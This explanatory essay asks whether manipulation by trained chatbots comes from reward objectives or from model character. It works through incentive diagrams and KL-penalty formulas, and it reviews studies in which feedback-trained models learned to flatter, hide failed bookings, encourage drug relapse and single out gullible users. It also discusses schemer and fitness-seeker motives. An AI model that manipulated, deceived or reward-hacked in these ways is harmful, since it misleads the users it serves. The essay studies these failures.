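# Experiments to tell whether AI manipulation comes from the training objective or from the model's dispositions

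## Two explanations of why a trained model manipulates people

AI systems built on language models sometimes manipulate their users by flattering them, leaving out inconvenient facts, or playing on their worries. Researchers explain this in two main ways. On the objective-centered account, manipulation appears when, and because, the training objective rewards influencing people. On the disposition-centered account, it depends mainly on tendencies the model acquired earlier, from the text it learned to imitate and from training meant to give it a character. The two accounts imply different fixes. Researchers can test them against each other by changing the objective or the character and seeing whether the model manipulates people more or less.

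In a hypothetical case, a company trains a wellness chatbot on the ratings, from one to five, that users give its replies. A user writes that she has slept badly for two months and plans to treat it with a supplement. A candid reply would tell her that after two months she should see a doctor. Instead, the chatbot has learned to tell her that she obviously knows her own body better than most people do. She rates the reply highly and never sees a doctor.

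Manipulation means influencing a person by distorting, withholding or arranging information, or by exploiting a weakness, so that they make a worse decision than they would if informed. The flattering reply fits this definition because it withholds the advice and exploits the user's wish to feel competent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between manipulation and rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine. Its definition also requires that the manipulator subvert the person's reasoning deliberately. The definition used here omits that condition because the two accounts disagree partly about whether a trained model has anything like a purpose when it flatters.

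How often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) is different from how well its attempts work (efficacy). Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They measured propensity by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and efficacy by recording changes in what participants believed and did. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. The two explanations are mostly about propensity. But user ratings reward flattery only when it works, so training might remove the clumsy attempts and keep the effective ones, and counting cues would then miss part of the change. The model also had a covert goal even in the condition where it wasn't told to use manipulative cues, so the study shows how the model pursues an assigned goal but provides little evidence of how often it manipulates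 without one.

### How a model acquires habits and rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict what a story character will say or a forum poster will write next, it needs some representation of that person's beliefs, aims and manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that the resulting model can simulate many personas. These presumably include both flatterers and blunt doctors.

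Midtraining is further training on documents, after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. It can change how the model represents AI systems. Marks and colleagues favor writing stories in which AI systems behave admirably and adding them to the pretraining or midtraining data.

Character training is meant to give a model stable values or traits, often based on a written constitution. Anthropic wrote one for its Claude models, and Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which later training elicits. The wellness company's constitution might require the chatbot to be candid about health. If the training works, the chatbot gains a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whether or not the current training objective rewards it.

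In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, training assigns each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more probable. The policy is the trained model, viewed as a rule that gives the probability of each response in each situation. The prior is how probable each behavior was before the reinforcement learning under study began. Developers often add a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving the policy away from the model it started from. The objective is everything that training selects for: the reward, any penalties, and choices made outside the algorithm, such as which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the company keeps. In the wellness case, the rating is the reward, and flattery is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high reward in a way the developer did not intend.

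### Manipulation that the objective pays for

The objective-centered account has its most exact statement in Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a training problem as a graph of causes, with one node for the system's decision and one for what it maximizes. Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to win clicks and can win more of them by changing the user's opinions. The wellness chatbot has the same shape:

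```
reply (D) ---> user's self-view (X) ---> rating (U)
    |                                       ^
    +---------------------------------------+
```

The lower arrow stands for the effect of the reply's content on the rating. The upper route runs through the user. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what the system observes, there is a decision d for which every optimal policy satisfies

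E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the rating under the optimal policy, and U(X_d) is what that rating would be if the user's self-view were the one reply d would have produced and nothing else changed. Suppose the candid reply's content earns 3 points and the flattering reply's content earns 2, but only flattery inflates the user's self-view, which adds 2 more. Flattery is then optimal, with 4 points against 3. If the user read the flattering reply but had the self-view the candid reply would have produced, the rating would fall to 2, so the incentive is 4 − 2 = 2 points.

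For graphs with one decision, they prove that an incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. When such a path exists, some but not all choices of numbers create the incentive, and without one, none do. They acknowledge that the theorem does not measure how strong an incentive is. An incentive to influence someone is also not necessarily an incentive to manipulate them, because sound advice that helped the user sleep would also affect the rating through her state of mind.

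The trained policy may also differ from the optimal one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives, which concern what optimal policies would gain from controlling a variable, from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Applying the diagram's result to the chatbot requires assuming that training comes close enough to the optimum for the model to learn to flatter. This is plausible when flattery is easy to discover by chance, but it is an empirical claim about training that the theorem doesn't establish.

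The diagram suggests removing the reward that comes through the upper route. Everitt and colleagues would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, so that changing the user brings no reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action. If the candid reply is the default, flattery scores 2 and candor scores 3, so the model no longer has an incentive to flatter.

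A model can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Some drift occurred even when recommendations were random, because the simulation assumes that people grow fonder of whatever they see. The experiment measured drift in simulated preferences, not manipulation. The method is safe only where side effects that the model has no incentive to cause are harmless, and it requires a correct causal graph and some way to observe the delicate state. It is also harder to apply to a wellness chatbot, which is meant to change how users feel. An objective that ignores every effect through the user's feelings stops rewarding honest comfort as well as flattery.

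### Manipulation as part of a character

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against inferring a model's aims from its reward. His example is an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the agent to do so, but it need not make the agent care about the button. Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as hard for anything that accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is always the only red object, training equally favors agents that go to red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. He concludes that developers should stop looking for outer objectives that are safe to maximize and work out how to grow good cognition inside the model.

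High ratings might in the same way build a habit of agreeing, a habit of soothing anxious people, or a drive to be rated highly. But Turner's argument is about motives, and it does not contradict the prediction that ratings that favor flattery will make flattery more common, since he holds that reward strengthens what earns it. He does not discuss manipulating users, and he says he had not yet analyzed what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

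Marks and colleagues address that case with their persona selection model, in which pretraining supplies a repertoire of characters. Post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain the behavior. Training on a reply should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would have given it. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behavior. Models trained to slip insecure code into answers to simple requests went on to express a wish to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad effect disappeared, although the code was the same. That is hard to explain without something like an inference about character. These results concern insecure code and hostile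 statements, so applying them to manipulation takes a further step. If the persona selection model holds for the chatbot, rewarding flattery about sleep should produce a generally more ingratiating assistant, perhaps one that also hides bad news about money.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their persona model is, and one possibility they raise comes close to the wellness case. If a developer trains an assistant to maximize user engagement, the training might produce a crude mechanism that switches among personas until one holds the user's attention. The system would then be driven toward engagement even if no persona had that aim, so an auditor who examined each persona would find nothing wrong. Marks and colleagues have not observed this. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training will give such mechanisms more opportunity to develop, but their impression, for which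 they offer no measurement, is that the persona model predicted behavior no worse as post-training grew during 2025.

### Selection among motives

Mallen and Shlegeris took a middle position in 2025 with their behavioral selection model, which one of them restated in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. They consider an AI's cognitive patterns, the pieces of its processing that drive its actions, and ask which patterns act during training in ways that cause them to survive into the deployed system. Some patterns ("fitness-seekers") aim at reward or at survival itself. Others ("schemers") pursue a distant goal and seek influence in deployment as a means to it. Still others ("kludges") are bundles of tricks that happened to score well, such as telling users what they like to hear.

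If flattery earns the best ratings, the optimal patterns of all three kinds flatter during training. They behave differently out of distribution, in situations unlike those in training. A kludge would probably keep saying pleasant things. A capable fitness-seeker might look for new ways to raise its score, such as coaxing users into rating every message, and a schemer would flatter only as long as that served its longer plan. So the objective explains why the chatbot flatters in training, but not how it will behave in new situations. According to the restatement, the model omits the effect of an AI system's own reflection on its motives, which might turn out to be the dominant cause.

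*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a forum post, makes the same point in terms of character. In a simulated business negotiation, honest collaboration, strategic flattery and subtle coercion may close the same deal on similar terms and earn the same reward. Something other than the reward must then determine which one the model learns, and the prior is the obvious candidate. A standard formula for combining prior and reward makes this exact. The post also warns that a character can drift during heavy reinforcement learning, and it admits that no existing result cleanly separates the effect of a model's motives from the effect of its actions.

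### Strong and weak forms, and what depends on them

In its strong form, each explanation attributes manipulation to a single factor. If only the objective matters, a chatbot with an ingratiating character should manipulate no more than a candid one under a silent reward, which neither favors nor penalizes manipulation. If only the disposition matters, a candid chatbot should stay candid even under an opposing reward, which favors behavior that its character training forbids. Defenders of either strong form are hard to find. Everitt and colleagues analyze optimal policies and do not claim that dispositions have no effect. Turner thinks reward builds the dispositions, and Marks and colleagues allow for drives that do not belong to any persona.

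Only the weak forms, on which one factor matters most, are still in dispute, and they are harder to test. An experiment that changes only the reward can show that reward matters, but not that it matters more than character. Comparing the two takes a crossed design, which tests every combination of settings for two or more factors so that researchers can measure their joint effect. Even then, the result depends on how much each factor is varied. If researchers change the reward a lot and the character only slightly, reward will look dominant.

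The wellness company still has to decide what to fix. If the ratings are the main cause, its engineers should change what they reward, perhaps by asking users a month later whether the advice helped, or by rewarding the chatbot according to the ratings a model predicts users would give if they had not been influenced. A better constitution would do little while every flattering reply still earned a five. If the main cause is the character that the model brought into training, fixing the ratings would remove one incentive to flatter, but the chatbot would still flatter users in situations the reward doesn't cover. The company would then do better to spend its money on midtraining documents, character training, and checking whether the character survives the reinforcement learning that follows.

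## Where the two explanations predict different results

The wellness company can measure the factor that each explanation treats as decisive. It can sample the chatbot's replies before reinforcement learning begins and count how many are flattering, and it can compare the ratings that flattering and candid replies earn. It can then use a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to predict the rate of flattery after training. Comparing that prediction with the strong form of each explanation shows which experiments could tell the two apart.

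### Prior and reward in one equation

Take a single situation, such as the message about the supplement, and write y for a possible reply. The starting model gives the reply a probability π_ref(y), which is the prior, and training gives it a reward R(y). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the starting model, and β is the price of each unit of movement. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

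π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we put this in place of R(y) in the first equation, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)].

The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the optimum.

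In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the result as a belief update. The starting model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever responses earn the highest reward, and the starting model no longer affects the optimum.

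Now compare a manipulative reply m with an honest reply h. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

log[π*(m)/π*(h)] = log[π_ref(m)/π_ref(h)] + ΔR/β,

where ΔR = R(m) − R(h). The log-odds of manipulation after training are the log-odds before training plus the reward advantage of manipulation divided by β. If every reply is one kind or the other, and all replies of a kind earn the same, the equation also holds for the total probability of each kind.

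| Rate before training | ΔR/β = 0 | ΔR/β = 5 | ΔR/β = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 60% | above 99.9% |
| one in a million | one in a million | about 0.015% | about 55% |

A behavior with a 1% prior starts at odds of 1 to 99. Five units of ΔR/β multiply those odds by e⁵, or about 148, which makes them roughly 3 to 2. The same five units leave a one-in-a-million behavior very rare. Each tenfold cut in a small prior subtracts about 2.3 from the log-odds, so offsetting it takes about 2.3 more units of ΔR/β. If character training took flattery from 1% to one in a million, it would therefore take about 9.2 more units to bring flattery to the same odds.

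In the wellness example, flattery earned 4 points and candor 3, so ΔR is 1. If flattery starts at 1%, it ends at about 2.7% when β is 1, 60% when β is 0.2, and above 99% when β is 0.1. The ratings and the chatbot's original character are the same in all three cases.

The equation measures character and reward in the same unit, so we can compare how much each matters. Suppose the company can choose among starting models whose rates of flattery range from one in a million replies to 10%, a span of about 11.6 units in log-odds. If training adds 3 units, the choice of model largely determines the outcome, but if it adds 30, every one of these models ends up flattering almost all the time. The strong form of each explanation is therefore roughly right in some range. Percentages can make character and reward seem to interact even though they simply add in log-odds. For example, adding five units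 raises a 1% prior by 59 percentage points but barely changes a one-in-a-million prior.

The prior depends on which stage of training a researcher studies. Character training may use reinforcement learning too. If one stage with reward R₁ and penalty β₁ precedes another with R₂ and β₂, and each reaches its optimum, the final policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R₁(y)/β₁ + R₂(y)/β₂), where π₀ is the model before both stages. The "character" that enters the second stage is then partly a product of the first stage's reward. An experiment can measure how one stage changes a given starting model, but it can't rule out that earlier rewards shaped that model's dispositions.

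### Whether training ever finds the behavior

Training would reach the optimum if it covered every possible reply, but it reinforces only the replies that the model happens to produce. If a manipulative reply has a probability of one in a million and the run draws 100,000 samples, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 10%. In the other 90% of runs, training cannot reinforce the reply, even if ΔR/β is 14 and the formula puts the optimal rate at 55%. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, covers the extreme case with a KL-control theorem, under which a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but in a run of limited length a very small probability has much the same effect.

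Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing the prior directly. They measured how often models recited a particular film quotation, a behavior that is unrelated to manipulation but easy to count. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to make the quotation more likely and others to suppress it, then rewarded all of them for producing it exactly. The open model Qwen2-7B rose from 3.5% to 99.9%. Its suppressed copy started at 0.00% in 10,000 samples and stayed there. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to only 10%, while a copy fine-tuned to start at 14% reached 98.7%.

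Training in the two Qwen3-1.7B runs also fell short of the formula. At the optimum, the same reward and β multiply the odds by the same factor from any starting point. The published percentages imply that training multiplied the odds by about 465 in the run that started at 14% and by about 23 in the run that started at 0.5%. A low prior therefore held the behavior back more than the formula predicts.

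But a low prior protects much less when the reward credits partial progress. When Clay and colleagues scored answers by how closely they resembled the quotation, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. Another model initially solved a competition mathematics problem 4% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised that rate to 10%, while rewarding intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Under the same stepwise reward, a copy trained to avoid the answer never gave it, although its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it recovered parts of the reasoning.

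User ratings from one to five may resemble the stepwise reward more than the exact-match one. A slightly warmer reply might earn a slightly better rating, and each small improvement would make the next more likely to appear. Training could then reach a strongly manipulative style that the original chatbot would almost never have produced. Whether user ratings reward such small steps is an empirical question that a study of film quotations and mathematics can't settle.

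Long schemes are harder to find by chance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the probability of sampling a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A manipulative strategy that takes six separate moves, each with a 10% chance, has a one-in-a-million chance, though none of the moves is unusual. Simple flattery is easier to find, since most chatbots presumably flatter now and then before anyone rewards them for it.

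Measurements on single tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time) also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the base model can already do. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at places where a trained model and its base model diverged strongly. With one training method, the base model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of the tokens the trained model preferred at those places, and with another method to almost none. These findings are about reasoning tasks. They also leave room for new behavior, because a series of tokens that are each fairly likely under the base model can form a reply it would almost never have written.

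### Rewards that pay for manipulation, stay silent about it or penalize it

When ΔR is positive, the reward favors manipulation over honesty, as the wellness ratings do. When ΔR is zero, the reward is neutral, and the formula predicts no change in the odds of manipulation relative to honesty. When ΔR is negative, the reward penalizes manipulation. At ΔR/β = −5, for example, a 1% rate of manipulation falls to about 0.007% and a 90% rate falls to about 6%. A reward is clean if ΔR is zero or negative. A clean reward can therefore leave a lot of manipulation in place if it is neutral and the prior rate of manipulation is high.

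It is easy to mistake a paying reward for a silent one. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, analyze a reward that checks only whether a model's final answer is correct and ignores the style of its reasoning. At the optimum, the probability of a style s is proportional to

π_ref(s) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ(s)],

where μ(s) is how often the starting model gets the right answer when it uses that style. A style that succeeds 90% of the time gains on one that succeeds 45% of the time, although the reward never looks at style. The gain has a ceiling, however. However small β becomes, the odds at most double, because a correct answer in the weaker style earns just as much as one in the stronger style.

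That ceiling can disappear when success depends on a person's reaction. Suppose the company rewards the chatbot with one point whenever a user books a doctor's appointment, and suppose that every frightening reply works on 90% of users and every candid reply on 45%. A frightening reply then earns 0.45 points more on average than any candid one (ΔR = 0.45). At 1/β = 5, training raises the rate of frightening replies from 1% to about 9%, and the rate approaches 100% as β shrinks. Training would therefore increase manipulation even though the company rewarded a sensible outcome and never mentioned fear.

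Even a reward that doesn't systematically favor any response can change a model. Clay and colleagues gave models random rewards, for which the formula predicts no consistent change. On a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts, the open model OLMo 3 became slightly more certain of its responses, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32%. On a broad set of 10,000 prompts, it became less certain and lost ability everywhere. Clay and colleagues attribute the narrow result to repetition, because a model produces its most likely responses most often, so those responses receive random rewards most often. A chatbot that already tends to flatter might come to flatter more for the same reason. An experiment with a reward that neither favors nor penalizes manipulation therefore needs a comparison run with the same reward and prompts but a different starting character.

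A reward that doesn't address a model's character might also weaken that character. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, rewarding correct answers lowered a model's score for staying in an assigned role from 3.19 to 3.06, while including a variety of roles in the training prompts raised it to 3.41. The drop is small, and the roles came from prompts, so the result is at most weak evidence about what happens to a character that developers have trained into a model. The study did not measure manipulation.

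Penalizing manipulation is different from penalizing influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since people should be able to change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence. A chatbot that loses points whenever a user changes her mind would have an incentive not to tell her to see a doctor. And if the penalty depends on a grader that recognizes only crude flattery, subtler flattery still earns its full rating.

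### What each account predicts

The table sets out the predictions of each strong form and of the combined formula for four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Strong objective account | Strong disposition account | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward, manipulative prior | Little manipulation, and no more than from a candid starting model | Manipulation continues at about its old rate | A silent reward preserves the old rate; a penalizing reward lowers the log-odds by the size of ΔR/β |
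| Manipulative reward, strong character | Manipulation becomes common whatever the character | Manipulation stays rare | The outcome depends on whether ΔR/β outweighs the prior log-odds, and on whether training samples any manipulation |
| More reinforcement learning | More manipulation if the reward pays for it, none if the reward is clean | Little change while the character stays intact | Log-odds move further in the direction of ΔR, and do not move if ΔR is zero |
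| New opportunities for influence | Manipulation only where training paid for something similar | Manipulation wherever the character inclines toward it | No prediction without an added theory of generalization |

The hardest test for the strong objective account is to train a manipulative model on a reward that neither favors nor penalizes manipulation. If the manipulation persists, something other than that reward must be sustaining it. If it disappears, that counts against the strong disposition account, but only if the reward really was neutral. A penalty could also have removed the manipulation, and the formula would predict that too.

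A model with a strong character may not become manipulative even when trained on a reward that favors manipulation. It may have sampled manipulative replies and earned high rewards for them without adopting the behavior, or it may never have produced one. In the second case, its character kept manipulation from ever being rewarded, so the run didn't test whether the model would resist that reward. The model could still become manipulative in a longer run or under a reward that gives credit for small steps. Researchers can check by counting the manipulative replies the model sampled during training, then repeating the run after training the starting model to produce a few.

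The effect of more reinforcement learning also depends on whether the run has already reached the optimum for a fixed β. If it has, further training should change nothing, but most runs stop earlier. In an idealized algorithm, each step multiplies the probability of a reply by exp(ηR), where η is the step size, and then rescales. After t steps, the log-odds of manipulation have changed by ηtΔR, where ΔR is the difference in reward between manipulative and other replies, so adding steps acts like lowering β. The formula therefore predicts that manipulation will rise during a long run if the reward favors it. If the reward treats both kinds of reply equally, the same rise would count against the formula, and the researcher would have to look for an unnoticed reward for manipulation, random drift or a change in the model's character.

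### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each situation separately. If the company rewards flattery about sleep and never trains on questions about money, the formula leaves the chatbot's replies about money unchanged. Real models use the same network for both subjects, so training on one can change the other, as it does in emergent misalignment. The disposition-centered account's most distinctive claims are about this spillover, which the formula leaves out. Predicting behavior in new situations therefore requires a theory of how training spreads from one situation to another. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one candidate, and an experiment on new situations tests that theory more than it tests how the formula combines prior and reward.

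Many current training runs also use no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, drops it because models that learn long chains of reasoning move far from their starting point anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and reports that this allowed larger updates without destabilizing training. But *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes a trillion-parameter model, reports that training failed catastrophically without the penalty. *APO* (2025) describes models that learned a reasoning task faster without it but did worse on general benchmarks, apparently because they forgot more.

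Without a penalty, β is zero and the formula's optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward replies. The starting model can then matter only through what it samples, how training generalizes, and how soon training ends. Stopping early can replace much of the penalty's effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping a run once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. In such runs it makes more sense to treat ΔR/β as a measure of how strongly the whole run favored a behavior, estimated by comparing the behavior's log-odds before and after training. Some value of ΔR/β will always fit a single run, so testing the formula this way requires a second run from a different prior. The formula failed such a test in the film-quotation experiment.

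Even where there is a penalty, the effective β may differ from the value engineers set. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that widely used algorithms only approximate the objective from which the formula follows. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, found that two of their training recipes discard the scale of the reward. With either recipe, doubling every rating would double the calculated ΔR/β but have roughly no effect on training.

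The additive form of the equation has better support than its exact numbers. Hamidieh and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on a different reward, such as answer correctness or response length, and recorded how each reward changed the log-probability of responses. They added these changes together to predict the result of training on the rewards combined. The prediction recovered most of the gain in reward, often with an error about as large as the difference between two training runs. On some of the models, they had to rescale the total first. They tested whether the effects of different rewards add together and did not train on manipulation, so the result only indirectly supports adding reward to character.

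### Incentives that enter through an outer loop

The formula's R covers only the numbers the learning algorithm receives. Krueger and colleagues showed that selection outside that algorithm can bring back an incentive that the inner reward seems to lack. In their terms, an incentive is present if the behavior would improve performance. A present incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn the behavior more often than chance, even with ample training, and revealed if it would. The incentive is pursued if the learner actually learns the behavior.

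One of Krueger and colleagues' tests is a game in which an agent's score depends on its current and previous moves. In each round, the agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −½ for always defecting. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its current-round score, which should hide the reason to cooperate, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it did learn to defect.

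They then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. The reward did not change, and each agent still learned only from the current round. But agents that happened to cooperate scored better in the comparisons, so the method copied them, and cooperation often spread. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this more likely.

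The outer loop worked even when it compared the agents after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also exploited a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is benefiting from it. A learning algorithm without an outer loop could make the same mistake. In three of five runs, a simple method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, although it too was supposed to ignore the future.

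They also simulated a news recommender, which is closer to influence over people. The recommender learned to predict what users would click, and showing simulated users a topic always increased their interest in it. Population-based training, which selected for accurate predictions, improved accuracy, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a test on weak models could miss the effect.

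To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents among copies of the environment so that the benefits of each agent's actions went to the agent that replaced it. This brought the unwanted behavior close to its ordinary level in the simple tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but it did not work well in the recommender. All of these are toy settings, and the users were simulated, with interests programmed to change. The experiments show that selection can restore an incentive, but not how often this happens when companies train language models.

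The wellness company could create the same structure without population-based training. Suppose its reward comes from doctors who grade each reply for accuracy and candor, and flattery earns nothing extra. Every month, the company compares several checkpoints, keeps the one whose users return most often, and starts the next month's training from it. If users return most often to the checkpoint that flatters them, the company is selecting for flattery. With only a few checkpoints and a few rounds, this selection would be much weaker than in the simulations, and it could act only on differences that already existed among the checkpoints. Over a year, though, it could increase the rate of flattery while the training logs showed no reward for it. An experimenter who found manipulation and had inspected only the doctors' grades would wrongly attribute it to the model's character.

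## Changing the reward while the model stays the same

Under the objective-centered account, rewarding a model for influencing people should make it start to manipulate them, and then repairing the reward should make the manipulation fade. Researchers can test this on a single model. Experiments with language models have now tested both predictions, measuring flattery, omissions, lies and invented evidence, most of which count as manipulation under the definition used here. In the two largest studies, another language model played the people the trained model was trying to influence.

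### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by a language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up feedback and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down feedback. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labeled good more probable and replies labeled bad less probable. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until user satisfaction stopped rising.

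They ran this loop in four environments:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation such as gambling or drugs and gives high ratings to a chatbot that supports it.
- In booking-assistance, the booking tool fails where the user can't see it, and the user tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions the error.
- In action-advice, a user wonders whether to do something harmful. If she does it, the simulation gives her a good experience, which can raise her later ratings.
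- In political-questions, the user's wording reveals an opinion, and she likes to hear agreement.

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, though it gave some bad advice in action-advice and often agreed with users' politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It falsely told users that failed bookings had gone through. When a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, it replied, "You know your body best, so trust your gut." This is very close to what the hypothetical wellness chatbot learned to say about the supplement. Only the political agreement is a doubtful case of manipulation, since flattering someone's opinions need not lead them to a worse decision.

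The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Training models to imitate only the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the behavior doesn't seem to be specific to KTO.

The model learned to give these replies surprisingly fast, given that it explored only by random sampling and that the best-rewarded replies contradicted its safety training. The rating method probably helped. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave to each, and then ranked the conversations. A slightly more indulgent reply could therefore score a fraction of a point higher and earn a thumbs up. When training rewards such small steps, a model can learn behavior that was initially very unlikely. Williams and colleagues used the ranking because their simulated users were bad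 at giving sparse feedback when asked to. Real users give a thumbs up or down only occasionally, so a company that trained on real feedback might see the behavior emerge more slowly.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Most people would not reward a chatbot for recommending heroin, so the researchers mixed two kinds of user in therapy-talk. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw user profiles, presented as notes from earlier conversations, that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving the others appropriate advice.

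In one pair of conversations, a cook named Mateo says he yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. If the notes describe him as independent, the chatbot praises him for recognizing the harm and offers to explore its causes. If they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

This comes close to a controlled comparison of rewards within one model. The topics and the network are the same, but different users reward different replies, and the chatbot's behavior follows the reward. In another version, Williams and colleagues removed the traits about gullibility, so that gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The chatbot still learned to give harmful replies to the users who liked red. A defender of the disposition-centered account could attribute the first result to the model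 having learned from its pretraining text to take advantage of gullible people, but it is hard to think of an earlier disposition that would single out people who like red.

The model learned faster when user descriptions mentioned favorite colors than when they mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful, so it tried fewer harmful replies. If so, the safety training slowed the effect of the reward but did not prevent it.

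Targeting also depends on whether the model can tell users apart. Suppose a harmful reply gains G points of reward with a gameable user and loses L with anyone else. If a fraction p of users are gameable and the model can't identify them, the reply raises expected reward only when pG > (1 − p)L. G must therefore be more than L if half the users are gameable, and more than 49 times L if 2% are. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of user and identical opening messages, the model could distinguish them only from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, presumably because it was sometimes unsure which kind of user it had. In the conference version of the paper, Williams and colleagues (2025) accordingly say that a model *can* learn in training to target a 2% minority, where the earlier version said that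 it will, and add that the incentive depends partly on how easy those users are to identify.

Ordinary safety tests might not detect any of this, and a model that harms one user in fifty can look as safe on them as it did before training. Williams and colleagues used one benchmark that measures how far a user's stated opinion changes a model's answers to quiz questions. The model scored 0.14 before training, 0.21 after training on therapy-talk with only gameable users, and 0.13 when 2% of users were gameable. On a benchmark for toxic language, the same three models scored 0.12, 0.18 and 0.10.

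The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had never included written reasoning. In one case it planned to encourage a restaurant owner's methamphetamine use and wrote that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back to therapy. The prompt pressed the model hard to explain its motives, and Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. The transcripts are therefore weak evidence about whether the model had acquired a motive or had only learned which replies were rewarded.

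### Adding safety data and removing bad conversations

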